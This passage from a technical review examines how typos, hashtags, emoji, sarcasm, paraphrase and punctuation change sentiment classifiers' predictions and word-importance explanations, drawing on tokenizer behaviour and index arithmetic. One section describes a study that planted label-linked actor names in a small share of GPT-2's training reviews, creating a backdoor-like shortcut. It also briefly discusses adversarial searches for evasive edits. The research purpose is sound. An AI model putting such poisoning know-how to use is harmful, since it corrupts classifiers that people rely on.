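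The net loss of 1.1 points is only a lower limit on the flip rate. The basic cleaning combined several edits, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of an exclamation mark or a full stop.

### Hashtags

The hashtag comparison comes from Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*. Before analysing more than 300,000 tweets, they labelled 1,000 by hand and used them to choose a model and a way of handling hashtags. They tried removing the # symbol but keeping the word, and removing any run of more than two hashtags that was not part of a sentence. The scores are macro-averaged recall.

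| Handling of hashtags | VADER | Twitter-RoBERTa | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 50.9 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| Runs removed | 51.0 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| # symbol removed | 50.9 | 64.0 | 67.6 |
| Both removed | – | 65.9 | 67.6 |

XLM-T is a similar encoder trained on tweets in eight languages. The VADER figures are based on the average score of each tweet's sentences. This averaging raised VADER's recall from 50.4 to 50.9 before any change to the hashtags.

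Hashtag handling affected Twitter-RoBERTa most, raising its recall by 3.5 points. XLM-T gained 0.5 points, only a handful of changed answers on 1,000 tweets. VADER's results barely changed, probably because few of the hashtags were in its word list, as Koonchanok and colleagues suggest.

The gain for Twitter-RoBERTa may not carry over to other data. Every tweet in the collection had the hashtag #ChatGPT, which does not indicate the writer's attitude, and the researchers picked the best option using the same 1,000 tweets on which they measured the gain. Removing hashtags such as #terrible could easily lower recall.

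Dogan and colleagues added hashtags that should be irrelevant, such as #MondayMotivation, to tweets. In 75 manual trials, the hashtags turned 9 per cent of BERT's answers from right to wrong and 4 per cent from wrong to right. None of Twitter-RoBERTa's answers changed between right and wrong. When a script added the hashtags to every test tweet, the effect was usually small, but on the topic of atheism it lowered BERT's score and raised Twitter-RoBERTa's. The team suspects that hashtags happened to appear with certain labels in the training tweets. If so, a model may treat a hashtag as evidence for a label even when it means nothing to a reader, and a test with only one or two hashtags could miss the ones that change predictions.

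### Emoji, slang and sarcasm

Bhargava, Radaideh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Language Nuances on Sentiment Analysis*, studied tweets about nuclear power. They fine-tuned three variants of BERT and found that emoji had no significant effect on sentiment analysis. They suggest that emoji in these tweets mostly repeat feelings already expressed in words. That is plausible for a political topic, but in a post such as "great, thanks" followed by a rolling-eyes emoji, the emoji may be the only sign that the writer is annoyed.

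There is less evidence on slang. Researchers have tested it on inference models, which do a different task. Dogan and colleagues' first type of edit included similar short forms, such as "gr8" for "great" and "4" for "for". But the team reported these together with symbol swaps like "r!ghts", so the 33 and 23 per cent in the table can't be read as rates for slang.

Sarcasm caused many more errors than emoji. Bhargava and colleagues had two people label tweets for sarcasm and sentiment, and kept the 5,929 tweets on whose sentiment they agreed. Language models fine-tuned on nuclear-power tweets classified only 30 per cent of the sarcastic ones correctly, compared with 60 per cent for models fine-tuned on tweets about many topics. These were errors on unedited posts, not predictions that changed after an edit. A model that treats "great, another outage" as literal will probably classify it as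 positive with or without a typo.

The same team also used a language model to rewrite tweets in broken or fragmentary English. They chose tweets on which seven sentiment tools disagreed, such as "Not Negative News: Italy and France pen nuclear deal", which three tools called negative, three neutral and one positive. After the rewrite, most of the tools agreed on about 40 per cent of these tweets, giving them a high-confidence label. Accuracy rose by 6 per cent, which suggests the rewriting helped, though tools can also agree on a wrong label.

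### Rewording a whole post

In *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools*, Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of rewording on a much larger scale. They took five datasets, including tweets about airlines and about a political debate, and used software to generate several paraphrases of each text. The software gets about a fifth of its paraphrases wrong, so they discarded any whose meaning was too far from the original. That left about 93,000 texts in 34,760 sets, on which they ran VADER, two other tools built on word or concept lists, and three pre-BERT neural networks.

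Mammar Kouadri and colleagues reported that VADER gave inconsistent labels in only 8.5 per cent of the sets, against 40 to 45 per cent for the neural networks. The VADER figure conflicts with another result in the same study, which weakens what would otherwise be a strong argument for word lists. They also calculated how often two versions of the same text got different labels, averaged over the sets, and found a rate of 0.109 for VADER. If 91.5 per cent of the sets had no disagreement, the average could not be higher than 0.085.

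The averages for each dataset are a better guide. On the airline tweets, all six tools averaged between 0.15 and 0.20. VADER and a neural network called Text-CNN both averaged 0.15, but Text-CNN labelled 64 per cent of the tweets correctly, compared with VADER's 50 per cent. In some cases, VADER is consistent because it labels any text without a rated word neutral, so a paraphrase that also lacks rated words gets the same label. Over all the data, it labelled 28 per cent of the texts neutral.

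These rates aren't comparable with CheckList's because a paraphrase changes many words at once, and some of the remaining paraphrases probably changed the meaning too. The researchers also found, in a set of film reviews used for training, two versions of a sentence about *The Cockettes* that differ only in capitals, a quotation mark and a full stop. Human raters had scored one version 0.625, which counts as positive, and the other 0.375, which counts as negative. A model trained on such pairs could learn to respond to punctuation that doesn't affect the meaning.

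*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues, 2026) tested rewrites that reverse a post's sentiment, so the correct label changes. The study used 1,354 posts about the 2024 Mexican election, each labelled by three people. Three language models classified the posts and rewrote the positive and negative ones. The table gives F1 scores without examples in the prompt. For the rewrites, it uses the candidate that the model itself selected as most natural.

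| Posts | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals on which all three people agreed | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Originals on which they disagreed | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Reversed versions of agreed posts | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The low scores on reversed posts are hard to interpret. Each model classified its own rewrites, and nobody checked whether the rewrites expressed the opposite feeling, so a score of 0.27 could reflect poor rewriting, poor classification or both. The rewrites also exclude neutral posts, which the first row includes.

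The gap between agreed and disputed posts is more useful for planning a test of small edits. All three models did about half as well on the 37 per cent of posts where people disagreed. The models' margins between labels are probably narrower on those posts, so an edit should flip more of the predictions. A test set of only unanimously labelled posts would then understate the flip rate on a real feed. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues did not test this. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 5 but analysed only the labels.

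The main results in all these studies are flip rates, accuracy, recall or F1 scores, not shifts in logits. So when an edit changes few predictions, these results can't show whether the model barely reacts to the edit or has wide margins on the test posts. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests on the open models that Zhao and colleagues used and record the margins.

### Random edits and edits chosen to do damage

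A flip rate also depends on how the tester chose the edits. Natural noise consists of typos, strings of hashtags and similar irregularities in real posts. Software that makes random typos is meant to imitate this noise. An adversarial test instead searches for edits that change the model's answer, and counts a post as a failure if it finds one.

A simple calculation shows how different the results can be. Suppose each possible typo has a 5 per cent chance of flipping a post's label. One random typo then gives a flip rate of 5 per cent. If a search tries 20 typos on each post and stops when one works, and the 20 chances are independent, the failure rate is

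1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The reported rate for the same model is now 64 per cent instead of 5. In practice the chances aren't independent, because many typos can change the label of a post near the decision boundary and few can change that of a clear-cut post. The search would therefore find fewer failures than this, but still far more than a single random typo would. The 5 per cent figure measures how often an accidental typo changes a label, while the higher figure is relevant if someone wants to evade the model and can keep trying.

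The privacy study by Dogan and colleagues lies between the two. Its script edited the words most related to the topic, without checking the model's answers as it went. Users who want to hide their views would target the same words, whereas ordinary typos also fall on words that hardly matter. The study's losses of 20 to 28 per cent therefore overstate the damage to expect from careless typing.

Even the effect of random typos depends on how they are made. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model on maths problems at the 70 per cent setting with three kinds of typo. It scored 38.8 with typos based on keyboard layout, 12.0 with typos made without regard to it, and 16.4 with changes taken from Wikipedia's edit history. Some of the Wikipedia changes alter the meaning, which may be one reason they lowered the score more than the keyboard-based typos did. On inference, the three scores were much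 closer, between 38.8 and 43.2. It is therefore difficult to compare one flip rate with another without knowing how the typos were made.

### Whether flips cancel in a sentiment index

Many users of sentiment models are interested in an average over thousands of posts, such as the share that are positive each month, rather than in single posts. They may hope that label flips in opposite directions cancel out, but this share stays the same only if as many posts flip to positive as flip away from it, which is a fairly strict condition.

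Take a model with two labels. Let P be the share of unedited posts that it labels positive, a the share of those that noise turns negative, and b the share of negative posts that noise turns positive. The positive share becomes

P′ = P(1 − a) + (1 − P)b

so the flips cancel only if aP = b(1 − P). Equal flip rates aren't enough unless the two labels are equally common. If 70,000 of 100,000 posts are positive and 6 per cent of each label flips, 4,200 posts turn negative and only 1,800 turn positive. The index falls from 70 to 67.6 per cent. Collecting more posts doesn't help. The standard error from sampling 100,000 posts is only about 0.14 points, so the index would look very precise while being 2.4 points too low.

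Trends are more reliable than levels if the noise stays constant. Subtracting one month's P′ from another's gives the original difference multiplied by (1 − a − b), which is 0.88 here, so the index would still move in the right direction but understate the change by 12 per cent. This no longer holds if posts become noisier over time, for example because a platform attracts users who add more hashtags.

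There is some evidence that damaging a tweet's important words pushes predictions towards neutral. None of the 82 tweets that Dogan and colleagues edited by hand had a neutral stance. Before the edits, BERT labelled 6 of them neutral and Twitter-RoBERTa labelled none neutral. After the edits, BERT labelled 114 of the 738 versions neutral (15 per cent) and Twitter-RoBERTa labelled 99 neutral (13 per cent). This shift would shrink the gap between the positive and negative shares in an index. The net effect on an ordinary feed could be smaller, because a sample that included neutral tweets would probably also show some flips out of neutral.

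Large samples don't remove a model's bias either. Koonchanok and colleagues compared predicted and human labels on their 1,000 tweets and warned that XLM-T, the best of their models, would probably overcount positive tweets and undercount negative ones. They then applied it to 314,645 tweets and got 35 per cent positive and 19 per cent negative. They also reported that negative tweets fell from 22 per cent in December 2022 to 14 per cent in June 2023. That fall is more believable than the percentages themselves, provided that the model's bias did not change over those months.

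Comparisons between groups of writers are at greater risk, because some groups' posts are noisier than others'. Suppose 70 per cent of each group's posts are positive, and noise flips 6 per cent of positive labels to negative and 6 per cent of negative labels to positive in noisy posts. If a tenth of the first group's posts are noisy and two-fifths of the second's, the measured share of positive posts falls by 0.24 percentage points for the first group and 0.96 for the second. The second group would look slightly more negative only because more of its posts are noisy.

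The same amount of noise may also reduce the model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. At the 10 per cent setting, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen's average score across tasks fell by 17.5 per cent in Bengali, 5.6 per cent in English and 3.3 per cent in French. Gemma's fell by 11.9 per cent in Russian and rose by 2 per cent in English. These scores measure accuracy on tasks other than sentiment, so they don't show which way a sentiment index would move, but they are a reason to distrust comparisons between languages.

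Within one language, Smirnov and colleagues found that automatic classifiers underdetect emotions expressed by men. This error occurs on unedited posts, and typos could reduce or increase it. To find out, a tester would have to apply edits at each group's own rate and count the flips in each direction separately for each group. A single flip rate for everyone would miss the difference, because two groups can have the same rate while one group's posts flip mostly to negative and the other's mostly to positive.

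## Why a small change moves the score

Two models can have the same flip rate for different reasons, and the reason determines which fix will work. An edit can break a word into pieces that mean something else. It can add a word that is readable but rare in the model's training data, or one that happened to appear with one label in that data. It can add or remove a punctuation mark where the model stores information about the sentence.

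### How tokenizers cut up noisy text

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, first splits a text at spaces and punctuation marks. In each resulting string, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats the search on the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) adds typos to a sentence from a film review and shows how WordPiece splits it. The last row of the table comes from *Adv-BERT* (2020), which also tests BERT on misspellings.

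| Intended word | Typo | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| nature | natuee | nat + ue + e |
| rather | rathee | rat + hee |
| its | 8ts | 8 + ts |
| and | abd | abd |
| robustness | robustnesss | robust + ness + s |

The vector for "rat" is unrelated to the meaning of "rather", so the typo adds a false clue as well as removing a true one. A typo at the end of a long word tends to do less damage, because the tokenizer still finds "robust". The number of pieces is not a reliable sign of damage, since the typo "abd" stays whole because it is in the vocabulary, while the correctly spelled "communicates" splits into "communicate" and "s".

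RoBERTa and GPT-2 use byte-level BPE (byte-pair encoding), which starts from the bytes of the text and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, based on how common each pair was when the tokenizer was built. Every character consists of bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any string. WordPiece, however, replaces a whole string with a single "unknown" token if it contains a character outside the vocabulary. If a smiling emoji and a furious one are both missing from the vocabulary, both become this token, so the model can't distinguish them.

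The same rules apply to stretched words. For "soooo", WordPiece takes "so", or a longer match if its vocabulary has one, and splits the remaining letters into continuation pieces. BPE splits the word according to which runs of "o" were common in its training text. With either method, one more "o" can change the pieces, so a tester should print the tokens for every length in the test.

Hashtags are harder because they have no spaces between words. WordPiece separates the # from "#ihatethis" and splits the rest from left to right. If the vocabulary contains "ih", the tokenizer takes it and can no longer produce "hate". Even if it takes only "i", it can produce "hate" only if the vocabulary includes it as a continuation piece, which has a different vector from the word "hate". Whether BPE keeps "hate" together depends on which letters it joins first. Hashtags like this are common. The software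 in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* (2019) split 6,975 of the 12,128 hashtags in a standard tweet-sentiment test set into multiple words.

A tokenizer can also keep popular hashtags whole. In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021), this raised a model's F1 score for predicting country hashtags from 0.314 to 0.561 but did not help it detect offensive language. A whole hashtag gets its own vector, which suits a topic label such as "#ItsComingHome" (about winning the football World Cup). The feeling in "#ihatethis" comes from its words, so splitting it into those words seems more useful for sentiment.

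The space in "sure ???" changes the output of some tokenizers but not others. WordPiece produces "sure" and three question marks with or without the space, so the model receives the same input and automatically passes an invariance test. RoBERTa's tokenizer attaches a space to the token after it, so the question marks become different tokens. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, describe older networks that split text only at spaces. These networks treat "sure???" as a separate word with its own vector, and they can't connect it with "sure" if it didn't appear in the training data. Capitals can also have no effect, because the "uncased" version of BERT converts all text to lower case and so can't distinguish "GOOD" from "good".

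### How much of the damage comes from the tokenizer

Kumar and colleagues replaced random characters with characters from neighbouring keys in both the training and the test text. On sentences from film reviews, BERT's F1 score for sentiment fell from 0.89 to 0.80 when they replaced 5 per cent of the characters, and to 0.70 at 10 per cent. Even the lower rate is higher than it seems, since it puts an error in nearly a quarter of five-letter words.

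Kumar and colleagues attribute the losses to WordPiece's misleading pieces, but their own comparison of tokenizers leaves room for doubt. On a different task, judging how similar two sentences are, they replaced WordPiece with a tokenizer that splits only at spaces and marks every word outside its vocabulary as unknown. The correlation with human judgements fell from 0.89 to 0.69 on clean text. Replacing 10 per cent of the characters lowered it by another 0.28, compared with 0.24 for WordPiece. The misleading pieces worked better than unknown tokens overall but gave little extra protection against typos.

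A typo does little harm if the prediction hardly depends on the misspelled word, so which word it falls in matters at least as much as how the tokenizer splits that word. In *Adv-BERT*, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentiment was 92.9 per cent without typos. One typo in the most informative word, meaning the one where a small change in the vector would affect the model's error most, lowered it to 69.0 per cent. A typo in the least informative word lowered it only to 91.7 per cent, and a random typo lowered it to 86.1 per cent.

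A vocabulary built from tweets wouldn't remove much of the problem. Barbieri and colleagues compared RoBERTa's standard tokenizer with one trained on Twitter, and the number of pieces per tweet differed by at most 6.8 per cent on any of their tasks. They point out that a model can learn a new word as a sequence of pieces if the sequence appears often enough in its training data. The effect of splitting a word therefore depends mainly on whether the model has learned what the pieces mean together.

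### Unknown tokens and unfamiliar words

In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) tried to separate text that the tokenizer destroys from text that is merely unfamiliar to the model. He fine-tuned two encoders on clean text, ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters, WordPiece tokenizer) and RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters, byte-level BPE tokenizer). The task was natural language inference, with the labels entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral.

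Four rewrites then made the test text informal:

- Slang replaced standard phrases, such as "gonna" for "going to" and "homie" for "friend".
- Emoji replaced nouns and verbs such as "man" and "running", about three words per example.
- A filler expression such as "deadass", "no cap" or "tbh" went at the end of the hypothesis.
- The combined version made all three changes.

The test pairs came from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and MultiNLI, which includes fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

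| Rewrite | ELECTRA, SNLI | RoBERTa, SNLI | ELECTRA, MultiNLI | RoBERTa, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 93.1 | 81.5 | 90.6 |
| Slang | 88.0 | 92.8 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Emoji | 80.9 | 85.1 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Filler | 80.2 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 87.6 |
| Combined | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.1 | 88.0 |

Slang hardly changed the models' scores. On SNLI, emoji lowered each model's score by about 8 points, while fillers lowered ELECTRA's by 9 and RoBERTa's by 3. Emoji had little effect on MultiNLI, perhaps because its texts mention fewer of the people, objects and actions that the emoji list covers.

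ELECTRA has trouble with emoji because its tokenizer turns many of them into unknown tokens. On SNLI, 93.6 per cent of its emoji examples contained at least one unknown token, with an average of 2.9 per example. Slang and fillers produced none. If "man" and "woman" both become unknown tokens, the model can't detect the contradiction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman. RoBERTa had no unknown tokens, but emoji raised its number of pieces per word by 16.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for fillers.

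Aluguvelly reports opposite error patterns for ELECTRA on SNLI, with emoji shifting predictions towards neutral and fillers shifting them towards contradiction. His figures support only the claim about fillers. With fillers, the model labelled 14 per cent of entailment pairs and 17 per cent of neutral pairs as contradictions, compared with 4 and 9 per cent with emoji. For example, it labelled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction of a premise about two boys playing football. But it also labelled more entailment pairs neutral with fillers (15 per cent) than with emoji (11 per cent). If the three labels are equally common, it predicted neutral 34 per cent of the time with emoji, very close to the correct third. Emoji caused it to miss contradictions, which it labelled entailment nearly as often as neutral.

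He then tried two repairs. *Preprocessing* reversed the rewrites before tokenization, for example by turning an emoji back into a word. *Augmentation* added informal copies of about half the training examples, with the same labels. The next table shows accuracy on SNLI.

| Repair | ELECTRA, emoji | ELECTRA, filler | RoBERTa, emoji | RoBERTa, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 89.8 |
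| Augmentation | 84.7 | 89.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Preprocessing | 88.7 | 82.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Both | 89.0 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

For ELECTRA, preprocessing recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to emoji, even though it restored the original word only 73 per cent of the time. Augmentation recovered less than half, because training can't teach a model to distinguish identical inputs. The model could still learn to rely more on the surrounding words.

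ELECTRA could not read emoji, whereas RoBERTa breaks them into pieces. Aluguvelly argues that these pieces carry no meaning, but augmentation repaired the loss as well as preprocessing did. The pieces must therefore have contained usable information that RoBERTa had not learned to apply to this task.

Fillers were also unfamiliar to the models. They were in both vocabularies but absent from the inference training data, and augmentation removed almost all of the damage. The weak result for preprocessing is odd because the filter reportedly removed every filler. That should have restored the original text and an accuracy of about 89 per cent for ELECTRA, but the model reached only 82.4 per cent. Aluguvelly says a filter list can't cover new expressions, but the test used only expressions on the list. The result is therefore poor evidence that deleting fillers fails.

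Using both repairs raised ELECTRA's accuracy on the combined rewrite from 75.9 to 88.9 per cent, with no significant loss on clean text. GPT-4o-mini, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 81.6 per cent without any training on the task. With augmentation, RoBERTa's training failed completely until Aluguvelly gradually increased the size of its learning steps at the start.

The tokenizer results apply directly to sentiment models, because a tokenizer produces the same unknown tokens whatever the task. The accuracy losses apply only by analogy, because neutral sentiment differs from a neutral inference and sentiment has no equivalent of contradiction between two texts. People usually add emoji to a post rather than use them in place of nouns, and the tweets used to train a sentiment model probably contain many of the fillers. Fillers such as "lowkey" ("somewhat") and "deadass" ("seriously") would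 not belong in an invariance test for sentiment, because they can weaken or strengthen a feeling.

Wang and Dragut (2026), in *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify sentiment in reviews and tweets containing forms like "loooove" or "love!!!!". They deleted each word in turn, recorded how much the model's error changed, and scaled the changes to add up to 1 for each sentence. Words with stretched letters had an average share of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for words with repeated punctuation. Two other language models, GPT-2 and T5, showed the same gap. One explanation is that the tokenizer can keep "love" whole in "love!!!!" but not in "loooove". But the two kinds of emphasis came from different sentences, so the gap could also reflect which words people stretch.

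### Learned shortcuts

Even a token that is common in the training data can mislead the model. Dogan and colleagues suspected that the hashtags they added to tweets did this. Researchers call the cause a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created shortcuts deliberately to find out how a model processes them. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3 per cent), using a "good" actor only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. They then swapped actors' names in the test reviews and left everything else unchanged.

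| Test reviews | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% right | 96.8% right | 54.3% right |
| Negative | 69.9% right | 33.4% right | 87.4% right |

Accuracy fell by an average of 33 points when a review named the wrong actor, one whose name had been paired with the opposite label in training. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when a name appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the training reviews, about 25, and only 80 per cent of those had the expected label.

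These numbers are small for a tweet dataset. One in a thousand of TweetEval's sentiment training tweets is about 45, and a hashtag or user name could easily appear that often during one football match or product failure. It is unclear whether 45 tweets would be enough to mislead a Twitter encoder, since GPT-2 is a different kind of model and reviews are longer than tweets.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the shortcut inside the model. The first step happens mainly in an early layer, which processes the name and adds information associated with it. In the last layers, a few *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) then transfer this information to the final token, which GPT-2 uses to make its prediction. One head, which contributed most of the effect, attended more to shortcut names than to random names and pushed the prediction towards the label that went with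 the name.

To check this account, they ran the model on positive reviews containing a random name, but replaced the internal values in those components with the ones the "bad" actor's name had produced. Accuracy was 83.1 per cent with the random name, 63.5 with the "bad" actor, and 72.1 with the random name plus the inserted values. Inserting the values reproduced 11 of the 19.5 points lost. This is strong evidence that those components take part in the shortcut, but much of the effect must pass through other parts of the model.

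Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the name in effect determines the model's label before the model has processed the whole review. If a hashtag works the same way, rewording the rest of the post may do little to correct the prediction.

### Information stored at punctuation marks

Deleting a full stop can also matter because, although the mark has little meaning of its own, its vector takes in information from other tokens and can hold a summary of the words before it. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Tigges and colleagues (2023) that found sentiment information collecting at punctuation marks.

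Chauhan and colleagues tested how much three models depend on this storage. They fine-tuned GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, at one layer at a time, they set some of the vectors to zero. In the *necessity* test, they zeroed the vectors of full stops and question marks. If accuracy collapsed, the model depended on those vectors. In the *sufficiency* test, they zeroed all the others. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation vectors held enough information for the model to answer the questions from that layer onwards.

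| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In three of Gemma's layers, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, so other tokens must have held the same information. A second experiment by Chauhan and colleagues supported this. They replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different text and asked a question about that other text. At the fifth layer, DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other text about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 20 per cent at earlier layers. The effect on GPT-2 also peaked at the fifth layer, while Gemma's answers hardly changed.

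In GPT-2's later layers, the question mark mattered rather than the full stops, but this may be partly because of its position. The question mark ends the example prompts, and GPT-2 makes its predictions from the end of the text, so another token in the same place might have become just as important. The tests also used a logic task, and the models were not the encoders that most people use for sentiment. The tests show that a full stop can hold information about a whole sentence, but they give no reason to assume that it does in a particular sentiment model.

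### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is to print the tokens before and after the edit. If the two sequences are identical, the model received the same input both times. An unknown token in the edited post means the model has lost the information in the string that token replaced.

When a typo produces ordinary pieces, the tester can compare its effect with that of deleting the word. Suppose the margin for a positive post is 1.8. If it falls to 0.6 after either change, the misspelled word has the same effect as a missing one. If it falls to 0.6 after the deletion but to −0.4 after the typo, the pieces are probably adding evidence for another label, as "rat" might. If it stays near 1.8 after the typo, either the word still has its usual effect despite the typo or the model never relied on it. In the second case, deleting the word also leaves the margin near 1.8.

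For hashtags and other additions, it helps to track the positive logit minus the negative logit and to test positive and negative posts separately. The next table shows invented average changes in this difference for two models. "#zorvik" is a made-up word, so neither model can have learned to associate it with a label.

| Added hashtag | Model A, positive posts | Model A, negative posts | Model B, positive posts | Model B, negative posts |
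|---|---|---|---|---|
| #monday | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| #tuesday | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| #zorvik | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

Model A has probably learned a shortcut, since only #monday has an effect and it pushes every post towards negative. Counting the labels of the training tweets that contain #monday would help to confirm this. Any hashtag lowers model B's confidence, which suggests that it has not learned to ignore them. Adding training examples with irrelevant hashtags would be a sensible fix for model B. For model A, those examples would have to include #monday with both labels.

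Deleting a final full stop removes both the mark and a position where the model could store information, while replacing it with a semicolon keeps the position. If deletion moves the score and replacement doesn't, the position probably matters more than the mark. Confirming this requires access to the model's internal vectors, which most commercial services don't provide.

A single edit can affect the score in several ways at once. Misspelling a hashtag may split it into misleading tokens and also remove a shortcut the model relied on, and the two effects can cancel out.

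### Are short posts more fragile?

People often say that short posts are more fragile because each word counts for more. For a very simple classifier this is true. Suppose a model averages the vectors of a post's n words, and no vector is longer than C. Replacing one word can then move the average by at most

2C / n

so doubling the length of the post halves the largest possible effect of a single edit. Modern encoders don't weigh words equally, however, and one word can decide the label of a long post.

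Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, offer a way to examine the claim. Their measure reflects how many separate parts of a text could each change the label. Let f be the model's score for a text, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive, and let P be a group of words in the text x. The sensitivity of P is the variance of the score when plausible alternatives replace those words and everything else stays the same:

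s(x, P) = Var( f(X) ), where X differs from x only in P

The sensitivity of the whole text is the largest total that any division into non-overlapping groups can give:

bs(x) = max [ s(x, P₁) + s(x, P₂) + … + s(x, Pₖ) ]

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a language model replaced "seductive" with words that fit the surrounding praise, such as "charming" and "brilliant". The sentiment score stayed at +1, so the word's sensitivity was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" ranged from "bleak" to "beautiful", and the word's sensitivity was 0.58. Total sensitivity was 0.93 for the first sentence and 1.88 for the second.

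On simple classification tasks, including the sentiment of reviews, this total rose steeply with length among very short sentences and then levelled off. The shortest texts were therefore the least sensitive, contrary to the common claim. In a separate analysis of 445 film-review sentences, those with both positive and negative phrases were significantly more sensitive, but length had no significant effect. When 30 people rewrote sentences to reverse their labels, length also did not predict how many separate places they found to change.

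The measure is inconclusive for typos because the replacements were real words that often changed the meaning, and a good model should respond to those changes. But the levelling-off suggests why testers disagree. If total sensitivity stays the same as the number of words grows, the average sensitivity of each word must fall. A single random typo is then less likely to hit an important word in a long post, even though the long post has as many important words as a short one.

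Suppose that two words decide the label of a post, and a typo in either of them changes it. One random typo flips a 6-word post with a probability of 2/6, or 33 per cent, and a 24-word post with a probability of 2/24, or 8 per cent. If people make one typo in every six words, the longer post has four misspelled words, and the chance that they include at least one of the two is

1 − (20 × 19) / (24 × 23) = 0.31

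The two posts are now about equally fragile. Short posts will therefore tend to appear more fragile in a test that makes one edit per post, but may appear no different in a test that makes edits at a constant rate per word. The number of accidental typos depends more on the number of words than on the number of posts, so the constant rate better reflects ordinary use. One edit per post is more relevant to additions such as a single link or hashtag.

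Emphasis, such as stretched words or repeated punctuation, may be an exception. Wang and Dragut found that models classified sentences with these forms more accurately than sentences without them, but only when the sentences were no longer than about 80 characters. These forms may supply more of the evidence in short texts, so removing them there could do more harm. But Wang and Dragut compared different sentences rather than edited versions of the same one. On tweets alone, RoBERTa also showed no such advantage before fine-tuning on their data.

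To test the effect of length fairly, testers should compare short and long posts that had similar margins before the edit, because flip rates also depend on the margin. They should group posts with mixed feelings, such as "great camera, awful battery", separately, because Hahn and colleagues found that mixed feelings predicted sensitivity better than length did.

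## How word-importance explanations are computed, and where instability enters

Common attribution methods explain a prediction by running the model on many other inputs, most of them copies of the post with words removed. Each word's score depends on how the model responds to all of them. An edit to the post also changes these shortened copies, so it can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

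### Leave-one-out occlusion

The simplest method deletes one word at a time. The tester runs the model on the whole post, deletes a word, runs the model again and subtracts:

importance of w = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here x is the post, w is the word and f is the score to explain, such as the probability of the predicted label. Importance is positive for words that support the label and negative for words that count against it.

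A model with two labels, positive and negative, classifies the invented post "not bad tbh". The table gives the model's probability of "positive" before and after someone adds "!!!".

| Text | Original | With "!!!" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Without "not" | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Without "bad" | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

In the original, "not" has an importance of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and "bad" has 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, so "not" ranks first. With the exclamation marks, "not" has 0.78 − 0.45 = 0.33 and "bad" has 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38, so "bad" ranks first. (This assumes that "tbh" scores close to zero both times.) The label is still positive and the model is slightly more confident, as it should be after an edit that strengthens the sentiment, so a test that checks only predictions would pass this model.

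Exclamation marks should make the shortened post "bad tbh" more negative, but its probability of being positive rises from 0.20 to 0.45. A test that runs only the whole post can't detect this directional error. There is no right answer for the other shortened post, "not tbh", because it hardly means anything.

### How far an importance can move

Write x′ for the edited post. The change in a word's importance is

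[f(x′) − f(x)] − [f(x′ without w) − f(x without w)]

The first bracket is the shift on the whole post, and the second is the shift on the post without the word. If the two shifts have opposite signs, their sizes add up; otherwise they partly cancel. So a word's importance changes by at most the sum of their sizes. The importance of "bad" changes by this full limit, 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23. For "not", the limit is 0.33 but the change is only 0.17, because both shifts are upward.

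Suppose no word's importance changes by more than δ. The top word can lose at most δ and another word can gain at most δ, so the gap narrows by at most 2δ. The top word therefore stays on top if its lead is larger than 2δ. In the example, δ is 0.23, so the lead would have to exceed 0.46, but it is only 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. With a lead below 2δ, the top word could change but won't necessarily.

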